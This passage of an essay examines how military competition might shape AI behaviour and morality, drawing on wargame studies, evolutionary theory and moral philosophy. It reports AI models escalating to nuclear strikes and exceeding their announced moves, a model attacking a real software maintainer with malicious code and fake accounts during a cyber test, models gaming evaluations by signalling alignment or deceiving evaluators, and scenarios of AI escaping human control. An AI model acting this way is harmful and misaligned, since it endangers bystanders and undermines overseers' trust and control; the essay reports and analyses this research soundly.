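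The groups in this study never competed for a prize, and an agent that left its group did not weaken the group's defence. But the results suggest that how AI agents treat outsiders may depend heavily on the first examples they see. An army that gave its agents a shared record of past operations would be teaching them how to treat the enemy, even if it did not intend to.

### Simulated nuclear crises

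Wargames come closer to the decisions of real governments. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) let language models run simulated countries and found that several tended to escalate conflicts. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested three later models in 21 simulated nuclear crises. In each, two models led rival nuclear powers. Every turn, both assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

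The percentages in the table cover all the games each model played, including one against a copy of itself. The wins cover only games against other models.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

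After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level moves, but went further than it had announced in 60–70% of its more serious ones.

The models showed restraint only by using less violence. In 329 turns, none chose any of the eight available ways to give ground, which ranged from a minor concession to surrender. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned to exploit this. When a deadline made defeat certain, it used nuclear weapons in every game. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training taught GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that enough pressure can override, though he can't check this from outside the company.

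The models also differed in how they spoke about civilians. Gemini threatened to launch its missiles at the enemy's "population centers". GPT-5.2 never made such a threat and described its strikes as limited to military targets. Those limits would not have saved many civilians, because the simulation sometimes represented accidents by making an action more extreme than the model had intended, and both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began that way. One had started as a strike meant to avoid cities. Gemini started the only all-out war that a model chose deliberately.

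The rules explain some of this aggression. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession would therefore usually lose territory, and winning did not require keeping civilians alive. But the rules didn't force either side to fight. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a crisis over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. When Claude played against itself, both sides were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game was over by the seventh.

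Payne's study included only 21 games, and newer models have since replaced all three that played. He also didn't have humans play by the same rules for comparison. His results are better evidence that models behave differently from one another, and that a deadline can drastically change how a model behaves, than of how often any AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike.

### A bystander in a cyber test

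In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with access to the internet. The model tried to plant malicious code in an unrelated software project, and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, a real person, into accepting it. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the incident in a simulation, starting just before the attack. To the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. This did not lower the rate of attack, and Mythos 5 still attacked in every run with all 16 additions. Yet once the summary contained enough of this information,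 the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise.

In this test, an explicit ban restrained the model far more than information about the victim did. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, though that is still a poor record of obedience.

In a wider test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. When Mythos 5 did not try, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning. Newer Claude models may do better partly because they more often suspect that someone is testing their alignment. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the responses it received were fake.

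This was a cyber test, not a war, and the model had no rival group. The maintainer was a bystander. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training which rewards finishing the task caused the behaviour, but their evidence is indirect. If they are right, a model can learn to disregard outsiders from ordinary commercial training, before any military selection takes place.

### From these experiments to real armies

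None of these experiments combines rival groups, copying of the winners and the freedom to treat opponents well. OpenAI Five and the Core War warriors were trained on rewards that counted an opponent's gain as a loss, so they could not have learned mercy. Mercy might still help in a real war, where enemies can trade, surrender, retaliate or hold prisoners.

A better test would resemble Choi and Bowles's simulation. Groups of AI agents could choose to trade or fight, and researchers would copy the instructions or trained models of the groups that did best. They would measure generosity to teammates and to outsiders separately. They would copy agents at random in a second set of groups to show how much of any change came from selection. They would also need to run a version that Choi and Bowles left out, in which groups could grow without fighting.

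Payne's results suggest that the outcome would depend on the kind of war the researchers simulated. An army that chose the model with the best record in his games without a deadline would pick Claude and reject GPT-5.2, but it would do the opposite if it used the games with a deadline. Armies don't choose models by wargame scores alone, and civilian demand has shaped most of the models they choose from. So military competition has probably done little so far to shape how models behave in simulated crises, though that behavior is evidence about what armies might end up using.

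## Would AI forces need morality, or people, in order to cooperate?

Darwin found it hard to explain how natural selection could favor bravery, since brave men die in battle while the men who stay at home raise the next generation. An army can't copy a brave soldier, but it can copy a trained AI model onto as many machines as it can build. If every machine in a force runs the same model, the force contains no variant that shirks and could become more common.

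### The Price equation for identical copies

The Price equation, which Bowles applied to hunter-gatherers, adds selection between groups to selection within them:

Δp = var(pj) × βG + E{var(pij)} × βi

Suppose each force in a series of wars runs copies of one model. Some forces use a model that sacrifices machines for the rest of the force, and others use a model that doesn't. Within any force, pij is the same for every machine, so var(pij) is zero and the second term disappears. All the variation lies between forces, which makes FST equal to 1, and the equation becomes

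Δp = var(pj) × βG

Nothing inside the force selects against self-sacrifice, so it spreads whenever it makes a force more successful.

Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism*, derived the same result for animals living in clonal groups. They found no mathematical difference in this respect between a clonal group and a single organism, so biologists can treat the group as if it were one animal trying to leave as many descendants as possible. Applying the formula to armies does not show how any real force behaves.

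Even among copies, a sacrifice must help the group more than it costs it. Suppose a model sends 10 drones ahead as decoys. If they save 15 others, the force ends up 5 drones better off and the model tends to spread. If they save only 6, the force ends up 4 drones worse off and selection works against the model. (Bowles's formula for c* would allow an unlimited sacrifice when FST is 1, but only because it leaves out what altruists' sacrifices cost the group as a whole.)

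Drones also differ from most animals in that they don't reproduce. The army copies a stored file, whether or not any particular drone comes back. The closest parallel in nature is an insect colony in which only the queen has offspring. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extended the clonal result to such colonies, where selection acts only between colonies. But if the workers' genes control what the colony does, the full result requires the workers to be related to the queen. Similarly, the software on drones in the field must still resemble the stored file. If engineers at the front had rewritten it, the army would learn little about the file from the drones' victories.

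### What copies could do without

The Turkana beat and fine cowards because each warrior would be safer at home. Guilt and sympathy presumably help too, since a man who would be ashamed to desert needs less watching. Human groups needed these punishments and emotions because their members' interests conflicted. AI copies that pursue one shared objective under one command have no such conflict, so they could cooperate without norms, punishment, guilt or sympathy.

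Whether a force needs sympathy in order to cooperate matters for outsiders. Darwin expected sympathy to widen from the tribe to all of humanity, and a soldier who has learned to pity a wounded comrade can also pity a wounded prisoner. A force that cooperates without sympathy may have none to extend to outsiders. Today's language models learn about sympathy from human writing, and their makers train them to be considerate, so an AI force might still show some. But its cooperation wouldn't depend on sympathy, and selection for victory would not preserve sympathy that made winning harder.

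The shared objective is essential, because two copies that each try to maximize their own score are still rivals. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine language models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The researchers then told the models how similar their partner was to them, from 0% to 100%. At 100%, six of the nine always cooperated, mostly on the reasoning that their partner would make the same choice. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at higher levels.

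Cooperation based on similarity also became much harder with more than two players, and Kundu and colleagues' theory suggests why. If each player thinks there is a probability b that any other player would match a change of strategy, the outcome that n players settle on can fall short of the best common outcome by up to 1 − b^(n−1) of the range of possible payoffs. When b is 95%, the shortfall can reach 5% for a pair but 72% for a group of 26. Exact copies would avoid this, but agents are exact copies only if they have the same model, compression, surrounding software and instructions.

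Telling models that they face themselves can even make them less cooperative. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), most models instructed to pursue the common good contributed slightly less to a shared fund when told they were playing against themselves. Commanders would therefore do better to give their machines a common goal than to rely on them to recognise one another.

### Mixed forces and captured machines

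Real AI forces are unlikely to consist of identical copies of one model. The Pentagon buys models from several rival firms, and allied states bring their own. Armies also have a good reason to want variety, since an enemy who finds a flaw in one model could exploit it in every copy. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) compares this to farmers planting several varieties of seed so that one disease can't destroy the whole field.

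Variety can bring back the free-rider problem. Suppose an army buys drones from two firms and orders more from whichever firm's drones survive best. It will order more of a model that hangs back while the other leads the attack, and will gradually fill up with cautious drones. If one force is 80% bold drones and its enemy only 20%, FST is 0.36 again, as in the two villages.

The army could prevent this by fixing each firm's share of its orders. Gardner and Grafen show that selection within a group also stops if all its members can expect equal success, even when they differ. Such a group is still not quite like a single organism, because an improvement that needs several different members to change together may never begin.

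A commander can decide how losses are shared within one army but not across an alliance, where each state would prefer its partner's machines to take them. Allies with AI forces would need agreements, inspections and penalties, much as allies with human forces do. Today's models do not make up for this by cooperating more readily with one another. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models and found that most cooperated no more with other models than with copies of themselves.

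An enemy could also capture or hack a machine and turn it against its own side while it still looked like the other copies. Similarly, nearly all the cells in an animal's body are genetically identical because they descend from one cell, but mutations can still make some of them cancerous. A force would therefore have to check its machines' messages and cut off any machine that behaved strangely. Encryption and monitoring software could do this kind of policing without anything like a conscience.

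### When would AI groups need trust?

Separate groups of AI agents with no common commander might have more use for honesty. In the peaceful state of Choi and Bowles's simulation, people do well by trading with other groups. A tolerant person who meets a group that is 85% tolerant gains about 0.022, more than twice the 0.01 that an altruist gives up for their own group.

Nobody in that simulation can break a promise, but a real trading partner can take the goods and not pay. Suppose an agreement between two AI groups is worth 10 a year to each, and either could gain 30 at once by breaking it, but doing so would end the trade for good. A group gains by breaking the agreement only if it expects it to last less than three more years. If other groups would also refuse to deal with a cheat, breaking it is even less attractive.

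Competition could therefore favour AI groups that keep their commitments, provided they expect to deal with each other repeatedly, can find out who has cheated before, and can't get what they want more easily by force. AI groups might even let others inspect their models, whereas human negotiators can't let anyone inspect their intentions. However, a group could show one model and use another.

This kind of trust would protect useful partners and dangerous rivals, but it would offer little protection to a group too weak to trade or retaliate, such as the Melians.

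### Would AI cooperation include people?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that people could end up in that weak position. He points out that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, because models differ, developers base new ones on old ones, and companies and governments adopt the ones that work best. He expects competition to favour selfish systems, meaning ones that spread at others' expense, intentionally or not.

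Hendrycks then considers whether the mechanisms that made humans and other animals cooperate would also make AIs cooperate with people:

- Reciprocity lasts only as long as people have something to offer in return. Humans cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens.
- Kin selection would lead AIs to favour other AIs, which resemble them far more than we do.
- Group selection would favour mixed groups of humans and AIs only if the humans made those groups stronger. Otherwise groups made up only of AIs would outcompete them.
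- Moral reasoning would protect people only if it led AIs to conclusions that are good for humans, and if the AIs then acted on them.

He has more hope for incentives, for consciences that internalise norms, and for institutions in which cooperative agents band together against exploitative ones.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that Lewontin's conditions also describe dog breeding. Breeders have made many breeds meek and obedient by keeping aggressive dogs from reproducing. Competition needn't make products dangerous either. Airlines compete partly on safety, and flying has become much safer. Boudry and Friederich consider AI domesticated as long as people decide which systems to copy. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs could become selfish and domineering if they "went feral" and competed to copy themselves without human control.

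This is a good objection to the claim that competition will make AIs selfish by default, but it is less reassuring about armies. Boudry and Friederich concede that a military could select AIs for lethality and that such systems would still count as domesticated. An army would want machines that, much like a good guard dog, are gentle with their owner and savage with strangers. Selecting for this could produce something like parochial altruism without any machine being selfish.

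Biologists have since taken up the argument. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which AIs reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment selects them. They want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", according to a press release from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN.

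In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves. But he denies that current models deceive people for their own benefit, because deceiving people has no effect on how widely a deployed model will spread. That reason seems too strong, since the Pentagon bases its decisions about which AI projects get more money partly on usage. A model that impressed its users by misleading them could therefore spread, even if it didn't want to.

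If AIs escaped human control, their early behaviour might be misleading. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population of AIs that people first select for alignment and then stop controlling. The mix of AI types then changes only gradually, so the population can remain well aligned for a while even if selection no longer favours alignment.

### If states no longer need their citizens

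AI could weaken people's position even if it stayed obedient. Many people won rights when governments needed them as soldiers, workers or taxpayers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, but perhaps even more because states can't function without them. If machines do the fighting and the work, this second reason disappears.

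In the earlier example of a ruling class at war, sharing the vote made the class 20 worse off but was worth 25, because it raised the chance of victory by 25 percentage points. If drones do most of the fighting, willing citizens might raise that chance by only 5 points. Sharing the vote would then be worth 5, which is less than the 20 the class would lose, so the class would refuse.

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil. Governments with large oil revenues can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and need to bargain less with taxpayers. Automation would also remove soldiers and police officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grew. Rivalry between states makes automation harder to resist, because a country that insisted on human soldiers and officials might fall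 behind one that didn't.

In the milder version of their scenario, crime falls, public services improve and elections continue, but voters have less and less influence. In the extreme version, people might lose even basic freedoms. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while human power gradually declines. This objection is serious for the extreme version, since chip factories and power grids need a working economy and a competent government. It is weaker for the milder version, because the state there still works very well.

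### What states would still need

States still depend on people for money. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of US national output goes to pay for labour, so a government that impoverished its workers would also impoverish itself. Drones depend on miners, factory workers, power station staff and repair crews, and a strike by any of them could hold up a war. Governments also rely on most people obeying the law and paying their taxes without being forced to, because coercing everyone would take enormous resources. These are strong reasons to expect the bargain to survive if only armies are automated, but they become weaker if AI also takes over most civilian work.

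Rights can also outlast the need that produced them. Women kept the vote after the munitions factories closed. Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Citizens of countries with independent courts and competitive elections may therefore keep their rights even when the state could manage without their help. People who have not yet won such rights would have less to bargain with.

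Rulers would still need willing officers, but far fewer of them. A ruler who needs 10,000 soldiers to clear the streets of his capital has to worry about what thousands of them think of the order. If 100 operators could do the job with drones, he could choose them for their loyalty and pay each of them 100 times as much. A model that refused unlawful orders might replace some of the restraint that soldiers provided, but in the Anthropic case the US government treated the chance that a model might refuse as a reason to reject its supplier.

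Conquered people would have even less to bargain with than citizens. The Assyrians kept deportees alive partly because they needed farmers and craftsmen, and a victor with machines to do that work would not need them. But a highly automated economy could feed a defeated population with a tiny share of its output, so mercy would require less sacrifice than it did from any earlier conqueror.

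## Can a morality shaped by war be true?

Many people believe that they should stand by their comrades, and that they owe less to an enemy than to a neighbour. Suppose these beliefs became common because groups that held them won wars. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) uses an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce to show why this origin might matter. A woman believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that someone gave her a pill designed to make her believe it. Her belief could still be true (one species does grow there), but she has lost her reason for holding it.

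Doubting a norm because war spread it is a debunking argument, meaning an argument that a belief loses its support because something unrelated to its truth caused it. Such an argument can't show that a belief is false, so proving that war spread a norm would not prove the norm wrong.

### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street makes an argument of this kind against moral realism, the view that some moral truths don't depend on our attitudes. For a realist, a massacre would be wrong even if everyone approved of it.

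Street starts from the claim that natural selection had an enormous influence on what people value. Almost everyone thinks they should put their own children before strangers and return a kindness. Ancestors with the opposite tendencies would have left few descendants. Selection acted mainly on simpler feelings we share with other animals, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it, and those feelings influenced our considered judgements. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't their own, we would probably think differently about infanticide. Street admits that this history is partly speculative and makes her argument conditional on it.

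Realists must then decide whether selection had any relation to moral truth. If it had none, relying on our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We could arrive, but only by extraordinary luck, because the boat could end up in so many other places.

The alternative is that selection favoured the ability to recognise moral truths, because ancestors who could tell what they had reason to do survived more often, just as those who noticed predators did. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and argues that a simpler one is better. Parents who felt that they ought to care for their children left more descendants because they cared for them, whether or not the feeling was correct. It is also unclear how failing to recognise a moral truth would have reduced anyone's chances of survival in the way that failing to notice a predator would.

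Tracking also can't explain tendencies we reject on reflection, such as treating people worse just because they are outsiders. The simpler hypothesis can, because people who favoured their own group mostly helped relatives and others likely to help them in return.

### The tracking test

Street points out that her dilemma doesn't depend on Darwin. Any cause of our values raises it if the cause was influential enough to put most of them in doubt and if science can explain its effects without mentioning moral truth. War easily meets the second condition, since Bowles's formula for the largest sacrifice that war could support has no term for whether the sacrifice is right. War probably doesn't meet the first condition, because parenthood, trade, returned favours and deliberate design also shaped what people value. A debunking argument from war therefore threatens only the norms that war spread.

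The tracking test is whether such a norm would have spread even if it had been false. Suppose you are 50% confident that a norm is right, and then learn that it spread by conquest. If conquest spreads 80% of right norms and 40% of wrong ones, your confidence should rise to 67%. If it spreads 80% of both, because all that matters is whether they help armies win, your confidence should stay at 50%. But it should fall if you had trusted the norm mainly because it seemed obvious, since people who had inherited the opposite norm would find that one just as obvious.

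The test has a technical problem because many realists think that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise. On that view, it makes little sense to ask what would have happened if cruelty had been right. The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?* replies that most moral beliefs concern contingent matters, such as how to treat distant strangers. We can also keep the moral truth fixed and change which norms help groups win wars. If the norm of sparing prisoners would have become rarer had it made groups lose, then it spread because it was useful.

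Within an army, the conduct that helps it win is often also morally right. An army whose officers steal the soldiers' pay fights badly, and stealing their pay is also wrong. Soldiers fight better when they are fed, paid and able to trust each other, and all of this is good for them. War can therefore favour honesty and fairness within a group for reasons connected to what makes them right. This connection doesn't hold when a group can win by harming some of its own members, for example by shooting frightened conscripts who desert.

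When a moral belief is about enemies, its success in war has much less to do with its truth. Athens gained the island of Melos by killing its men, and would have gained it just the same if the killing had been permissible. Victors often spared people who were useful or whose friends could retaliate, but neither fact determines whether someone's life matters. The belief that enemies count for less would have helped an army commit a profitable massacre whether or not the belief was true, so its success is no evidence for it.

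### Can realists explain the match?

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that realists need to explain why our moral beliefs match independent moral truths. His explanation is an example of what philosophers call a third-factor account, because it links the beliefs to the truths through something else:

1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Selection gave us beliefs that favour whatever promotes survival.
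3. Whatever promotes survival is usually good to some extent, because survival is.
4. Many of our moral beliefs are therefore roughly true, even though their truth didn't cause us to hold them.

The obvious objection is that the first step is itself a moral belief that selection would have given us. Realists can fairly answer that we can't check our senses without relying on them either. But a people who had evolved to value conquest could defend their values the same way, starting from the premise that conquest is good.

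Enoch's argument is weaker for war than for evolution in general. In the example of the two villages, the winners replaced 100 people with 100 of their own, so the war did not increase survival overall. If everyone's survival is good, a norm that leads to such wars is not good on balance. To defend the norm, a realist would have to assume that only the winners' survival is good. A third-factor account can therefore support care among comrades, but not indifference to the lives of enemies.

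Other realists reject the dilemma more directly. *Darwin and moral realism* (Skarsaune, 2011) takes a single normative claim and argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if the claim is true and the other if the claim is false, so the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts they already had. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) defends tracking itself by arguing that the three main objections to it fail.

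The claim that selection favoured true moral beliefs is most plausible if moral facts are ordinary facts that affect people's lives. Suppose a fair arrangement is simply one that benefits everyone. A group that could recognise such arrangements would find it easier to keep its members, and might win more wars. Street replies that selection would also have influenced our belief that this is what fairness is, so the same problem arises for that belief. Another difficulty is that a group at war mainly needs to recognise arrangements that benefit its own members, rather than everyone.

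### Can reason correct what war supplied?

Realists also argue that reflection can correct our inherited values. Street answers that we can judge a value only by our other values, so if selection distorted them all, we would be correcting distorted values with distorted ones. *Can rational reflection save moral knowledge from debunking* also defends debunking arguments against the appeal to reflection.

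Street's answer is much weaker when applied to war alone, because people can judge what war taught them by values that came from elsewhere. A man may think it wrong to burn a neighbour's house because the children will be cold, and he can then notice that an enemy's children would be just as cold. His concern for children probably comes more from parenthood than from war.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argue in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* that one way of defending objective ethics against Street also supports impartiality over self-interest. They claim that evolution debunks views that favour ourselves or our own people, but doesn't threaten universal benevolence, the principle that everyone's good counts equally. *Evolution and impartiality* replies that if this argument works, we must also give up our conviction that suffering is bad. Evolution can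 easily explain that conviction, since animals that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants. If we can defend the conviction despite its evolutionary origin, the argument against partiality fails.

We also can't conclude that a belief is true just because war would not have favoured it. Street mentions the possible judgement that we have reason to scream at something because it is purple, which would have been equally useless to an army. Concern for enemies needs support from other beliefs we have reason to trust, as in the case of the cold children.

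### What would we endorse on reflection?

Street rejects realism. On the anti-realist view she uses as an example, a moral judgement is true for someone if it would survive when they tested all their values against one another. A value that came from war can pass this test. Loyalty to comrades may well survive, while contempt for outsiders fails if it conflicts with something the person values more.

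The difficulty with this view is that the result depends on the values people start with. If a nation of conquerors had values that all fit together and all favoured conquest, then on this view they would make no mistake in destroying a neutral island, whereas a realist could say that they were wrong. The Athenians were not quite such people, since many of them came to regret their vote on Mytilene.

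The history of a belief also matters under anti-realism. Dale and Saad point out that if people would drop a belief on reflection because of how it evolved, evidence of that history counts against the belief even on the anti-realist's terms. Realists and anti-realists can therefore both ask whether people would still accept a norm about enemies once they understood why they held it.

Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that knowing moral facts, even ones that hold independently of our minds, doesn't settle what to do.

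### Does safety widen morality?

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, ask when people extend moral concern to outsiders. They compare hostility towards outsiders to the armour of water fleas. Some species of water flea grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing, because armour uses energy and makes them slower. Hostility to outsiders has drawbacks too, because it prevents trade, marriage and alliances between groups. Buchanan and Powell suggest that people evolved to become more exclusive when they detect signs of threats such as attack, disease or competition for scarce resources, and can become more inclusive when those signs are absent.

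They call inclusive morality a luxury good, meaning that it is likely to be widespread and stable only where people are fairly safe and prosperous. Safety isn't enough on its own, so they also emphasise markets, literacy and open debate. They predict that concern for outsiders will shrink if danger returns, or if powerful people who benefit from fear persuade others that it has.

If the theory is right, what people think they owe an outsider depends partly on how threatened they feel. This is sometimes reasonable, because an attack can justify shooting the attacker. But an epidemic or a food shortage doesn't make a foreign child's life less important, so anyone who believes it does is responding to fear. The theory alone can't show that safe people see the moral truth more clearly, since safety might also distort their judgement. Showing that would take a separate argument for including outsiders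 in moral concern.

Buchanan and Powell use the example of the British campaign against slavery, which they say took place when Britain was richer and physically safer than ever before. The timing partly supports them. The mass petitions of 1792 came in the last year of peace before a long war with France, and the campaign then lost ground amid fear of revolution. But the House of Commons voted to abolish the slave trade in 1804, when Napoleon was assembling an army to invade England. The bill stalled in the Lords, and Parliament did not pass the ban until 1807, when Britain was still at war but the victory at Trafalgar had removed the danger of invasion. Safety seems to have helped, although it was less complete than they suggest. The evidence on prosperity is more ambiguous, because Britain had grown richer while its slave trade was expanding.

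France is a harder case for Buchanan and Powell. It abolished slavery in 1794, when it was at war with much of Europe, and Napoleon restored it in 1802, two months after making peace with Britain. Their theory would lead us to expect the reverse. But French officials in Saint-Domingue (now Haiti) had freed slaves in 1793 because they needed soldiers, so the abolition looks more like one of the wartime bargains that won rights for excluded people. It also proved unstable, as Buchanan and Powell would expect of a reform made under threat.

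### Kant's hope

In 1784 the philosopher Immanuel Kant made a hopeful case for war in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View*. He thought conflict drives people to develop their abilities, just as trees in a forest grow straight because they compete for light. He also thought states behave towards one another like individuals without a government, and that war and the burden of arming for it would exhaust them until they agreed to live under common laws in a league that protects even the smallest state.

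Kant's mechanism can work even when the less moral side wins, because states learn from the losses of war, which winners also suffer. Each state must accept the law, so the law has to offer something to all of them. This makes the mechanism a better candidate than conquest for tracking moral truth, at least about how to treat outsiders who can inflict heavy losses in war.

Suppose two equally strong states go to war. The loser must give the winner land worth 40, and each side also loses 10 from the fighting itself. On average, each ends up 10 worse off, so both would do better to let a court decide. But a state with a 90% chance of winning can expect to gain 22 (0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 40 − 10), so it has no such reason to accept a court. Exhaustion from war therefore gives evenly matched states a reason to make laws, but it does little to protect much weaker people like the Melians.

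Kant's case would be strong if states made laws after destructive wars, obeyed them even when they would gain by breaking them, and applied them to the weak. The League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations followed the Second, after which it became rare for one state to eliminate another by force. But the League failed to prevent another world war within twenty years, governments have obeyed the laws of war best when the enemy could retaliate, and Russia has tried to conquer Ukraine. A nuclear war could also destroy the states that were supposed to learn from it, and Kant allowed that discord might end in "a hell of evils" instead of a league.

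Kant also acknowledged that states could have used reason to see from the beginning that they should form a league, with far less suffering. If so, people at most learn from war what they could have learned without it. Even then, they would have learned to obey a law without necessarily acquiring a good disposition, and Kant thought that good conduct without a good disposition was only "glittering misery".

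### Would military selection guide AI any better?

Kant argued that the burdens of war would push states toward peace. AI could weaken that pressure by letting a government attack without risking many of its own soldiers. AI also changes how war acts as a selective force.

| | Human beings shaped by war | AI systems chosen by armies |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Centuries for norms to spread, and longer for genes | Months, or less for a software update |
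| Who selects | Often nobody, though communities copied winners and redesigned their own rules | Officials, commanders and soldiers, under pressure from rivals |
| Can outsiders retaliate? | Often, but not after a complete defeat | Rival powers can, but poorly armed peoples mostly can't |
| Time for reflection | Sometimes generations between wars | Little, if armies want each new model within weeks |

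Military selection of AI is no better at tracking moral truth than war was with human beings. An army that rewards hits on targets will favour a system that ignores the risk to nearby farmers, whether or not the farmers' lives matter.

AI might still track morality better, because other influences could correct for this. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) observes that users' demands, rather than natural selection for survival and reproduction, provide the selective pressure on AI. So an AI system needn't have a parent's bias towards its own children or an evolved fear of strangers. People choosing AI systems can also reject a cruel one even if it wins, which natural selection can't do, and then install a better one on every machine.

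AI also starts with moral ideas that early human groups lacked, because it learns from human writing that includes the abolitionists' arguments as well as centuries of war propaganda. But it could inherit our bias against outsiders along with our objections to that bias. *Against Coercion* (2026) also notes that philosophers dispute whether the human moral sense tracks anything real.

There are also reasons to expect the selection of military AI to track moral truth less well. An army that rejects an effective but cruel system may fear that its enemy will adopt one. Officials can mistake a system that appears to have good values for one that does. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats evaluations as a selection pressure under which a model can benefit from signaling that it is aligned.

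*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their successors while humans decide which systems get computing power. In this model, if deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's success in the same way as real ability does, selection favours both. For example, a system with an ability of 6 that gains 2 by deception scores 8 and beats an honest system with an ability of 7. Harris suggests that objective measures of performance could reduce this risk. Battlefield results are one such measure, and they are harder to fake than a conversation with an evaluator. But they measure victory, so relying on them could produce systems that are more honest with their commanders but treat the enemy no better.

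Speed makes these problems harder to correct. The Athenians had time to reverse their vote on Mytilene, but an army could install a bad update on thousands of drones before anyone had examined its effects on civilians.

In principle, an AI system could do some of the reflecting itself. It might notice that it is loyal to one country because that country's army selected it, and conclude that this is no reason to think the country's enemies matter less. But Dale and Saad warn that a system which learns to reject bias towards its own group might also reject warranted beliefs, such as those about the importance of friends and family. Commanders want predictable weapons, so they would have good reason to train such doubts out of their systems. The people who choose the systems would then have to do the moral reflection, and they could act on it only if they were willing to give up a weapon that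 works.
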